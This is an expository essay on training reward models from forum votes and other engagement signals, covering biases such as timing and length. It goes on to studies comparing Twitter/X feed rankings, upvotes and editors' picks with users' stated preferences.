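Upvotes and replies are also only loosely related for individual Reddit comments. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared three reactions to each comment: the number of direct replies, the length of the longest conversation that followed, and upvotes minus downvotes. The first two had a rank correlation of 0.86 with each other, but only 0.35 and 0.33 with votes. A developer's choice of which reaction to train on therefore affects what the model rewards.

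### The first models trained on votes

To make chatbot replies less boring, Gao and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a group of models called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs of replies. In about 88 million of these pairs, people had written both replies, and the label showed which one got more of a given reaction. To limit confounds, they compared only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other and required a minimum gap in votes or replies.

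On Reddit comments from the following year, the model trained on votes picked the comment with more votes 68% of the time, compared with 53% when predicting from length alone. The reply-count model did better at its own task, with 75%, but it favoured different comments. In one example, the models scored possible replies to someone who loves natural language processing. The vote model scored an offer of a free textbook highest, while the reply-count model scored a request for a good review paper highest, because people upvote useful links and answer questions.

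The researchers also checked their models against people who couldn't see any votes. Five judges looked at each of about 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and chose the one they would rather send or receive. A weighted mix of the three reaction models agreed with the judges 63% of the time. Adding a model trained to tell human replies from random or machine-written ones raised agreement to 79%. The comparison didn't include that model on its own, so it's unclear how much of the 79% came from the votes.

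One likely reason for the jump is that Reddit comments nearly always make sense. A model trained on votes can learn to score helpful comments above dull ones, but its training data contains few examples of the fluent nonsense that chatbots often produced in 2020.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave votes a smaller role, using them in a middle stage of training. A model first learned to predict text, then learned from millions of public votes and edits, and finally from a small set of careful human judgements. They called the middle stage preference model pretraining.

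Most of the data for this stage came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the researchers scored each answer as

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, + 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1, those with 5 to 10 upvotes scored 3, and those with 11 to 21 scored 4. The asker's acceptance of an answer counted for about as much as doubling its upvotes. The researchers paired answers to the same question that had different scores, which gave them 5.8 million pairs. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

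The middle stage helped most when careful judgements were scarce. With 500 pairs in the final stage, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters on tests such as choosing the better summary of an article. Smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

Askell and colleagues' results suggest that the votes were a rough guide to what the later tests measured. A model trained in the middle stage only to prefer the winning text typically ended up worse than one that had skipped that stage. The stage helped consistently only when the model also learned to reproduce the winning text. The researchers suspect that a model trained on preferences alone picks up trivial features such as length.

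Throwing away part of the ranking also helped. In this version, the model saw each answer twice, once labeled "good" and once labeled "bad", and learned which label was right. The winner of each pair counted as good and the loser as bad. Compared with training on the ranked pairs directly, this raised accuracy after the final training stage by about 5 percentage points when that stage used 500 pairs and by 2 points when it used 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. An experiment with made-up rankings of symbols supported this.

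### Keeping pairs in which the later comment won

Askell and colleagues labelled Reddit comments by their votes without adjusting for when people had posted them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 2023, adjusts for this by pairing comments that answer the same post and including a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. One line of the dataset's documentation states this rule backwards, but the field definitions show that the preferred comment is never the earlier one. The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities where people ask for help or explanations, on subjects from baking to law.

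If the later comment had no more exposure than the earlier one and still got more votes, it must have received more votes per view. When the earlier comment has more votes, extra exposure alone could explain the difference, so the pair doesn't show which comment people preferred.

An invented example shows what the rule gains and what it costs. Suppose that the later comment is the better one in half of all pairs. When it is better, it overcomes its late start and wins 40% of the time, and when it is worse, it still wins 10% of the time by luck. Labelling every pair by votes then gives:

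| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Later comment has more votes | 25% | 80% |
| Earlier comment has more votes | 75% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100% | 65% |

The rule raises the share of correct labels from 65% to 80%, but it discards three quarters of the data. Reddit has so many comments that this is usually a good trade.

The dataset also leaves out comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question, as well as comments with a score below 2. It includes at most 50 comments from any post, so that a few huge discussions don't dominate.

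Stanford reports that FLAN-T5-xl, a language model trained on these pairs, picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time in discussions it hadn't seen. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across communities. Model size made little difference in two models the group released, which were also trained on some of Anthropic's human comparisons. The model with 780 million parameters scored 72.0%, and the one with 3 billion scored 72.8%.

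These figures measure how well a model predicts votes from people who could see the score. The dataset's creators warn that independent votes might differ, and that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources.

### How the timing rule can fail

A late surge of traffic breaks the rule only if the later comment is in a better position on the page when the new visitors arrive, which gives it an unfair advantage. If a post reaches Reddit's front page at noon, for example, the comments from 9 a.m. and 10 a.m. are both already there, and the new visitors can read either.

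Sorting by score can turn a small, lucky lead into a large one. Suppose two comments are equally good, and by noon the earlier one has four votes and the later one has five, by luck. Then 50,000 people visit. The later comment is on top, so 75% of them read it, while 35% read the one below. If 1% of readers upvote each comment they read, the later one gains 375 votes and the earlier one 175, for a final score of 380 to 179. The pair satisfies the timing rule because the later comment has the higher score, by more than two to one, even though neither comment is better.

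In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, rayhou (2023), a user of the dataset, asked its creators about this problem. They replied that a higher-scoring later comment must have overcome the earlier one's advantage at some point, even if its position helped it afterwards. In their view, the label therefore ranks the two comments correctly, although early voters have more influence than late ones. This argument is strong when the later comment had to overcome a big lead, but much weaker when one lucky vote was enough, as in the example.

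The creators added that sorting wasn't much of an issue in practice, partly because models predicted these labels about as accurately as they predicted Anthropic's direct human comparisons. However, this only shows that the labels are predictable. If sorting consistently favoured short jokes that people upvote within seconds, a model could learn to predict that too.

The rule may also introduce a bias. Because the later comment wins every pair, anything in the text that reveals lateness will predict the label, whether or not readers care about it. Signs of lateness can include corrections of earlier answers, references to them, and length, since long answers take more time to write. A model that had learned only to recognise late comments would score well on the test pairs, because the same rule produced them. Some of the 72% to 73% accuracy could therefore reflect timing.

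Developers can test whether a reward model relies on signs that a comment was posted late by giving it pairs of comments that appeared within seconds of each other, like the picture posts that Hessel and colleagues matched. If accuracy falls sharply, the model has probably been relying on those signs. Developers could also check whether the model tends to score the later of two comments higher when both have equal votes.

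### From Reddit votes to new readers

Creative writing is a natural use for votes, since a story has no correct answer to check it against. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built a dataset from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people write short stories in response to a prompt. They filtered it in four steps:

- They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).
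- They removed pairs in which the gap in upvotes was less than 25% of the winner's count.
- They kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes.
- They removed further pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one.

The last step was necessary because the longer story won 65% of the pairs that remained after the first three, so a model could have reached 65% accuracy on those pairs just by picking the longer story. The four steps left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

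To test whether the filters helped, Fein and colleagues trained small models on two less selective datasets. The first had 395,000 pairs and ignored posting times, and accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at about 65%. The second had 1.03 million pairs and used the timing rule but didn't balance length. Accuracy levelled off at about 70%, and the model usually chose the longer story. A model of the same size trained on the fully filtered data did better, even with far fewer examples.

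This is good evidence that filtering can matter more than quantity, but the 65% and 70% don't show exactly how much timing matters, because the two datasets also differed in size and only the smaller one excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes. The test pairs had also gone through all four filters, which gives an advantage to a model trained on pairs filtered the same way. For example, a preference for longer stories can't help on a test where the longer story wins half the time, even if readers do like longer stories.

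The most accurate trained model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the Reddit labels 78% of the time. The researchers also asked ten general-purpose models to judge the same pairs, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

Agreement was much lower when new readers judged new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six people in the United States and Britain then compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time.

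A split of 57 to 41 is a small difference for such an extreme comparison. The highest and lowest of 64 scores are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. In the bell-curve model of proxies, a score that correlated 0.3 with a reader's preferences would pick the reader's preferred story about 85% of the time at this distance. The observed split implies a correlation of only about 0.06.

The reward model's flaws may not fully explain the drop from 78% to 57%. Stories that one chatbot writes for one prompt are probably more alike than stories by different people, so readers may have had little basis for agreeing on which was better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. The new readers may also have had different tastes from the Reddit voters. But developers usually want a reward model to choose between outputs of the same language model, and the 57% is a better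 guide to how well it does that than the 78%.

General reward models also have trouble predicting the Reddit labels. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested six openly available ones on LitBench and six other benchmarks, and their accuracy on LitBench ranged from 57% to 70%. UltraRM-13B had the lowest average across all seven benchmarks but the highest score on LitBench. UniRRM-14B had the highest average but scored only 63% on LitBench. Voters on r/WritingPrompts seem to reward something different from what makes a good answer to an ordinary request.

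Votes also don't record voters' reasons, which matters for reward models that write a critique before choosing a winner. A model choosing between two options can write a bad critique and still be right half the time by chance, and training only on the outcome then reinforces that critique. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when their models had to write out reasoning first.

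Li and colleagues tried to fix this with 12,000 comparisons that had human-written critiques. They mixed these with 48,000 ordinary pairs, including some from LitBench's training set, and rewarded their models for covering the points a good human critic would raise. The larger of their two models scored 67.0% on LitBench before training, 66.7% after training on outcomes alone, and 69.6% after training with the critiques. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a small number of critiques can help in ways that more labels don't.

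### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

Reddit may simply be a poor source of votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three sites and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, then tested the models on judgements that had nothing to do with those sites:

| Source of votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena users | Objectively correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
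|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one, so the first column most directly tests whether forum votes predict independent preferences. Reddit votes were barely better than guessing. Stack Exchange votes were better on every test but still predicted fewer than two-thirds of the Chatbot Arena users' choices.

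This doesn't show that Reddit votes are useless. Wang and colleagues randomly paired answers with different vote counts and didn't use the timing rule, so exposure probably made some of the Reddit labels wrong. Stack Exchange also benefits from fairly strict moderation, and the researchers counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote.

Careful judgements achieved a similar result with far less data. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. It matched 62% of the Chatbot Arena choices, about as many as when it was trained on 800,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers.

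The mathematics result is surprising, because questions about integrals have little in common with ordinary chatbot requests. It also seems to conflict with the Stanford researchers' advice that a model trained on one community, such as cooking, will predict votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as cars. Both may be right, because a community's upvotes depend on its particular tastes and subject, while most of the benchmarks reward qualities that good answers share everywhere, such as being correct and staying on topic.

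Wang and colleagues then collected as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

- On adversarial tests, the better answer competes with one that reads well but is wrong, incomplete or off topic. Models of every size kept improving as they trained on more votes.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.
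- On subjective tests, where the standard is what people or GPT-4 preferred, performance soon levelled off or declined at every size.

More votes therefore made the models better at recognising mistakes, but not at predicting which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer. The subjective tests are the most relevant for a project that set out to model human preference.

Training on the votes was still useful as preparation for other data, as in the experiments at Anthropic. Adding a first round of training on the votes before HelpSteer2 raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7% on Chatbot Arena choices and from 60.8% to 69.3% on one programming test. When about 800,000 other preference pairs replaced HelpSteer2, the votes added less than a percentage point on Chatbot Arena choices.

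They also used these models when training their own chatbots. Having the reward model learn from votes first improved the resulting chatbot on all five of their internal benchmarks, with gains of about 1 point on open questions, nearly 5 on creative writing and 8 on programming.

### Length bias

Wang and colleagues suspect that scores on the subjective tests stalled partly because of style. People on Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 both tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, while the models trained on votes gradually gave less weight to length and formatting.

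The change was clearest for length. The researchers split Stack Exchange pairs that the model had not trained on by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model picked the winner in about 82% of the pairs won by the longer answer, but only 57% of those won by the shorter one. It had quickly learned that longer answers usually win. Over the rest of training, accuracy stayed about the same where the longer answer had won, and rose steadily where the shorter one had, with the logarithm of the number of pairs the model had trained on.

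More data can reduce this bias toward length because the model relied on length more than the voters did. Many short answers won in the labels, and the model eventually had to learn what was good about them. More data can't remove the voters' own preference for length, some of which may be reasonable, since a longer answer often reflects more effort.

To estimate how much style explained the results, the researchers added differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to each model's score, weighted to best fit the test labels. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests. But style was only part of the explanation. More training data still brought no improvement, and the adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where annotators followed detailed guidelines and performance had also stalled.

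Balancing the data by length, as Fein and colleagues did, is a stronger remedy, but it also removes any useful information that length carries. A model trained this way may undervalue a story that is better because it is more developed. This loss is usually acceptable for a reward model, because length is the easiest thing for a language model to increase, and even a slight preference for it in the reward model will tend to make answers longer and longer during training.

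### Whether large vote margins make better labels

Researchers disagree about how to use the size of the winner's lead in a pair. Stanford recommends training on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. In a test on cooking questions, one model was trained only on such pairs, with no more than five from any post. It had less data but cleaner labels, and it predicted votes on new pairs better than a model trained without these restrictions, except when the winner had more than about 3.5 times the loser's score. The experiment did not test the two restrictions separately, so the limit of five pairs per post may account for part of the improvement.

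Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger margins. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a separate model on each group:

| Difference in votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena users | Objectively correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 59.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
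| 11 or more | 62.5% | 60.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

Training on pairs with larger vote margins improved reward models' scores on RewardBench, where models trained on pairs one or two votes apart did noticeably worse than the rest. Larger margins lowered scores on RM-Bench and made almost no difference on the other two tests.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring margins differently. A pair of answers with four and two votes passes the ratio test, because one has twice as many votes as the other, but the difference of two puts the pair in the lowest group of the table. A pair with 100 and 89 votes is in the highest group but fails the ratio test badly. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes, so many pairs with a small difference have a large ratio.

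The two groups also used different tests. Stanford measured how well a model predicted further votes from the same community. Large margins should help with that because they reduce random error, but they don't reduce the systematic difference between what a forum upvotes and what other people prefer. That difference was probably the main source of error in the tests by Wang and colleagues. If so, a developer with plenty of data has little to gain from discarding close pairs, since random errors in the labels largely average out.

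Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, kept every pair and used the votes to decide how confident each label should be. If the two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, the training target is

P(first comment preferred) = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c, which they set to 1, pulls the target towards 50% when there are few votes. Ordinary training treats the winner as preferred with certainty. The different treatments of a margin can disagree sharply:

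| Votes | Ratio | Difference | Training target in *VPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 11.2 | 92 | 91% |
| 100 and 89 | 1.1 | 11 | 53% |
| 15 and 14 | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |
| 14 and 9 | 1.6 | 5 | 60% |
| 4 and 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 63% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 91% corresponds to a score gap of about 2.3, and a target of 52% to a gap of only 0.06. Training therefore no longer pushes the scores of two nearly equal comments far apart.

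Cho and colleagues tested this on the Stanford data with direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO. On a general set of requests, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model won only 33% of comparisons after ordinary training, but 55% after training with vote-based targets. For Pythia, a smaller model, the win rate was 56% with ordinary training and 57% with vote-based targets, a difference within the margin of error.

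Most of the gain for LLaMA didn't require vote counts. The model had a 52% win rate when every label was assumed to have the same 30% chance of being wrong. Ordinary training had made LLaMA overconfident, and any softening of the labels helped. Vote counts added about another three points, according to an AI judge. The experiment did not include human readers.

The formula also treats votes on two comments as if people had chosen between them. With 101 votes against 9, it assumes that 110 people compared the two and 101 chose the first. But some people may have upvoted both comments, and many may have seen only one. Herding makes the target even more extreme, because 101 votes may reflect far fewer independent opinions. A larger c would make the targets less extreme for every pair, including those where the votes were independent.

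Giving more weight to large margins can also strengthen the bias towards length. In the Stanford data, Cho and colleagues found that comments that won by a wide margin were about 15% longer on average than those that won narrowly, and models trained with vote-based targets wrote longer answers as a result. A developer who wants to use margins would do better to first balance the pairs by length within each range of margins.

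## Engagement compared with what users and editors say they value

Balancing vote data by length removes one bias, but a model that predicts votes perfectly will still reproduce every other difference between what people upvote and what they want. Measuring these differences requires a second judgement of the same posts, which some researchers have obtained by asking users directly and others by comparing votes with the choices of professional editors.

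### An audit of Twitter's feed

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

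Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that might only reflect whom people choose to follow. The chronological feed shows the result of those choices without any ranking. Even if the algorithm picks angrier tweets than the chronological feed does, users might want angrier tweets and have no way to say so, so the researchers also asked them about each tweet.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

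| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

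If the scores followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed 63% of the time. Users would say they preferred the algorithm's tweet only 52% of the time, or 45% if both tweets were political. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed.

Milli and colleagues, who had registered their hypotheses in advance, expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their feeds for retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed a similar pattern to the readers' own.

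The audit's participants weren't typical of Twitter users. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of users in a 2020 national survey. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, and authors learn to write what it promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit may understate the algorithm's influence.

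### The cost of giving users what they ask for

The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with the tweets Twitter's own ranking selected, those in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, were less partisan, and contained less hostility between political sides.

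Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side. A user who asks for less hostility may partly be asking to hear less from opponents.

The small pool of tweets may partly explain this result. The algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side. Ties are also common, because there are only three possible scores. If a user wants six of the tweets and is indifferent to nine, the last four places in the top ten go to some of those nine. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and tweets from the reader's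 own side did not become more common.

This drawback also seems to depend on how the groups are defined. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse, but their own party even after reflection.

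*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the study in which participants divided coins among types of content, also had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 build feeds by picking and ranking posts from a set of 15. Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did, but the sources near the top were more trustworthy. Their feeds were also less similar to the engagement ranking than random orderings were.

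However, participants built these feeds for an invented person and explained their choices aloud to a researcher, so they may have been fairer than they would be with their own feeds. The engagement ranking used the posts' original Facebook counts, which depend on how many people follow each page, so some of the mismatch may reflect audience size.

The study is also weak evidence about how common such gaps are. Participants spent a minute reacting to a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with a kind of low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who qualified for this test, 34 showed a gap, and the researchers dropped the other four from the study. But ten coins over eight posts average only 1.25 each, so someone with no strong views could easily "like" one post, give a similar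 one a single coin, and count as having a gap. The more informative result is that participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

### Likes, reposts and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) reports the study of 715 X users that made the news in August 2026. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024, so the results apply to an older version of the algorithm than the one whose weights X has since released.

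Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They compared these results with each participant's own ranking of the values. In the table, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

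| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (0.30 on the same scale), and they also liked and reposted posts that did, but replies did not follow this pattern. This suggests that using engagement is less of a problem than giving the most weight to the wrong kinds.

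In code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but at that weight they would have contributed about two thirds of the total score if the rest had been likes. With X's August 2026 weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, they would still contribute about 42%.

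This seems to conflict with the statistical model by Milli, Belli and Hardt, in which a reply was strong evidence that a user valued a tweet. But that model relied on the "See less often" button to identify tweets that users did not value. Somebody who enjoys arguing with a politician may never press that button, so the model would count the argument as a sign of value. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the person would, on reflection, rather have skipped the argument.

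The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They propose that Democrats reply to posts they dislike, which leads X to show them more of them, but they did not test this with an experiment. Epstein told Gault (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

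The negative correlations also have a simpler explanation. The researchers appear to have compared each person's values with a single list of how much X promotes each value, estimated across all users. X promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring. If most people rank caring near the top, the feed will look misaligned for most of them, even if X has learned nothing about what any one user dislikes. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

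### Upvotes and editors' picks

Newspaper forums allow another comparison, because editors highlight some comments and readers vote on them too. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) studied 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which pins its editors' picks above the discussion. For each of 1,511 discussions with pinned comments, the study compared those comments with an equal number of the most upvoted ones.

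Overlap here is the number of comments on both the editors' list and the most-upvoted list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If editors pin four comments and three of them are also among the top four by upvotes, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. The average was 59.5%, which is high for discussions that averaged 537 comments. An earlier study of the *New York Times* found only 17.2%.

Readers and editors at *Der Standard* probably agree less than the measured figure indicates. Readers see pinned comments first, so they have more chance to upvote them, and editors may notice a comment because it already has many upvotes. Böwing and Gildersleve therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on agreement.

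They also estimated how a comment's features relate to picks and votes. Each number below is a multiplier, so 1.17 means 17% more.

| Feature of the comment | Odds of being an editors' pick | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 1.73 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| More positive tone | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Author has more followers | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Addresses someone as "you" | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
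| Posted later | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The multipliers are for an increase of one standard deviation, except for "you", which a comment either contains or doesn't. Comments with varied vocabulary, which editors prefer, get more upvotes but even more downvotes. A site that subtracts downvotes will therefore rank them lower than one that counts only upvotes. That may be why the overlap with editors' picks fell to 54.8% when the researchers subtracted downvotes.

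Editors' picks are also an imperfect measure of quality. Editors strongly favour early comments, perhaps because they choose while an article is new, so timing would confound a model trained on their picks even more than one trained on votes. Editors also have a newspaper's reputation to protect. At the *New York Times*, they preferred articulate and conciliatory comments, while readers preferred direct and confrontational ones.

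Readers' votes may also be unrepresentative, because anyone can read the comments but only registered users can vote. Women made up 45% of *Der Standard*'s online readers but only 20% of its active commenters, and they may be similarly underrepresented among voters.

Böwing and Gildersleve also compared ways of sorting the comments, including by a model's prediction of each comment's upvotes. They scored each method by how early it showed comments with a given feature, from −1 (as late as possible) to 1 (as early as possible). For the first ten comments, sorting by predicted upvotes raised the score for varied vocabulary by 0.42 compared with random order, and the score for similarity to the article by 0.30. These were the largest effects of any sorting method. A vote count depends on many accidents unrelated to the text, while a prediction depends only on the features the model can see.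 Ranking by predictions, as feeds and reward models do, therefore favors those features much more strongly than ranking by vote counts.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, and the evidence for that position is better than critics of engagement tend to admit. A person can tell a researcher that they want accurate, balanced news without ever reading any, whereas someone who reads an article has given up time to do so. People may also give the answer that makes them look thoughtful, or the one they think the researcher wants.

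In June 2024, X began hiding who had liked a post, which let researchers directly compare what users say with what they do. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When "Likers" Go Private*, asked 203 American users how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. For six sensitive topics, including abortion and immigration, willingness was 3 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when likes were private, a relative increase of roughly 8% to 13%. For art and charities, it hardly changed.

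The researchers then looked at 154,122 real posts from 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some accounts were risky to be seen endorsing, such as those of politicians, extremists and sex workers, while others, such as those of singers and gamers, were safe. Likes for the risky accounts rose by 1% relative to the safe ones, with a margin of error from a 2.3% fall to a 4.3% rise. Likes didn't rise relative to reposts of the same posts either.

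This supports the defence of revealed preference, since people said they would behave differently and, as far as anyone can tell, they didn't. But 46% of the people surveyed learned of the change only from the survey, so they couldn't have responded to it before then. If a few very active or automated accounts give most of the likes, a change among ordinary users might also not show in the total.

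Larger experiments also support the defence. In 2020, users who were given chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed increased engagement. All X users could already switch to a chronological feed, so those who stayed with the algorithm had an alternative. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

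### Problems with reading use as approval

Böwing and Gildersleve cite research showing that most users of online discussions keep the default sorting. Many people never consider another option, so staying with a default feed is only weak evidence that they chose it.

The drop in time on chronological feeds is also ambiguous. It was smaller than the share of social media use that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributed to self-control problems, so the lost time could all have been time people didn't want to spend, or all time they valued.

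A person's behaviour while scrolling can also conflict with their behaviour while setting up their phone. Participants in the same researchers' experiment were willing to pay for a tool that limited their own use, which is revealed preference just as scrolling is. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to decide which behaviour to count.

The 2020 experiment tested chronological feeds more than it tested engagement. Guess and colleagues, who ran it with Meta, found that the chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they contained less uncivil language. Users who disliked the chronological feed may have been objecting to the political posts, and might have been happy with a feed ranked by something better than engagement. Milli and colleagues note that the experiment also found no significant effect on hostility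 between political sides over three months. It could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and authors started writing for a different ranking.

On X, by contrast, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. PsyPost reports that the experiment had 4,965 participants, who were paid to keep to their assigned feed. If a feed can change what people think within seven weeks, it helps create some of the preferences they later reveal. A rise in engagement with conservative posts would then be poor evidence that users had wanted such posts all along.

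In polls, people seem to prefer chronological feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll of Americans, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

People who like algorithmic feeds will tend to use them more, so the poll can't show whether heavy users' greater experience with the product makes them like the algorithm. Either way, the heaviest users' opinions influence engagement data much more than they influence the poll. If these users were a fifth of the public but spent four fifths of the total time, weighting everyone's answer by their time would turn a 46–26 lead for chronological feeds into a tie at about 40% each.

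Preferences also vary by age. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57% to 16%. Only 38% of those under 30 had preferred algorithmic feeds in March 2023, so these opinions can shift quickly.

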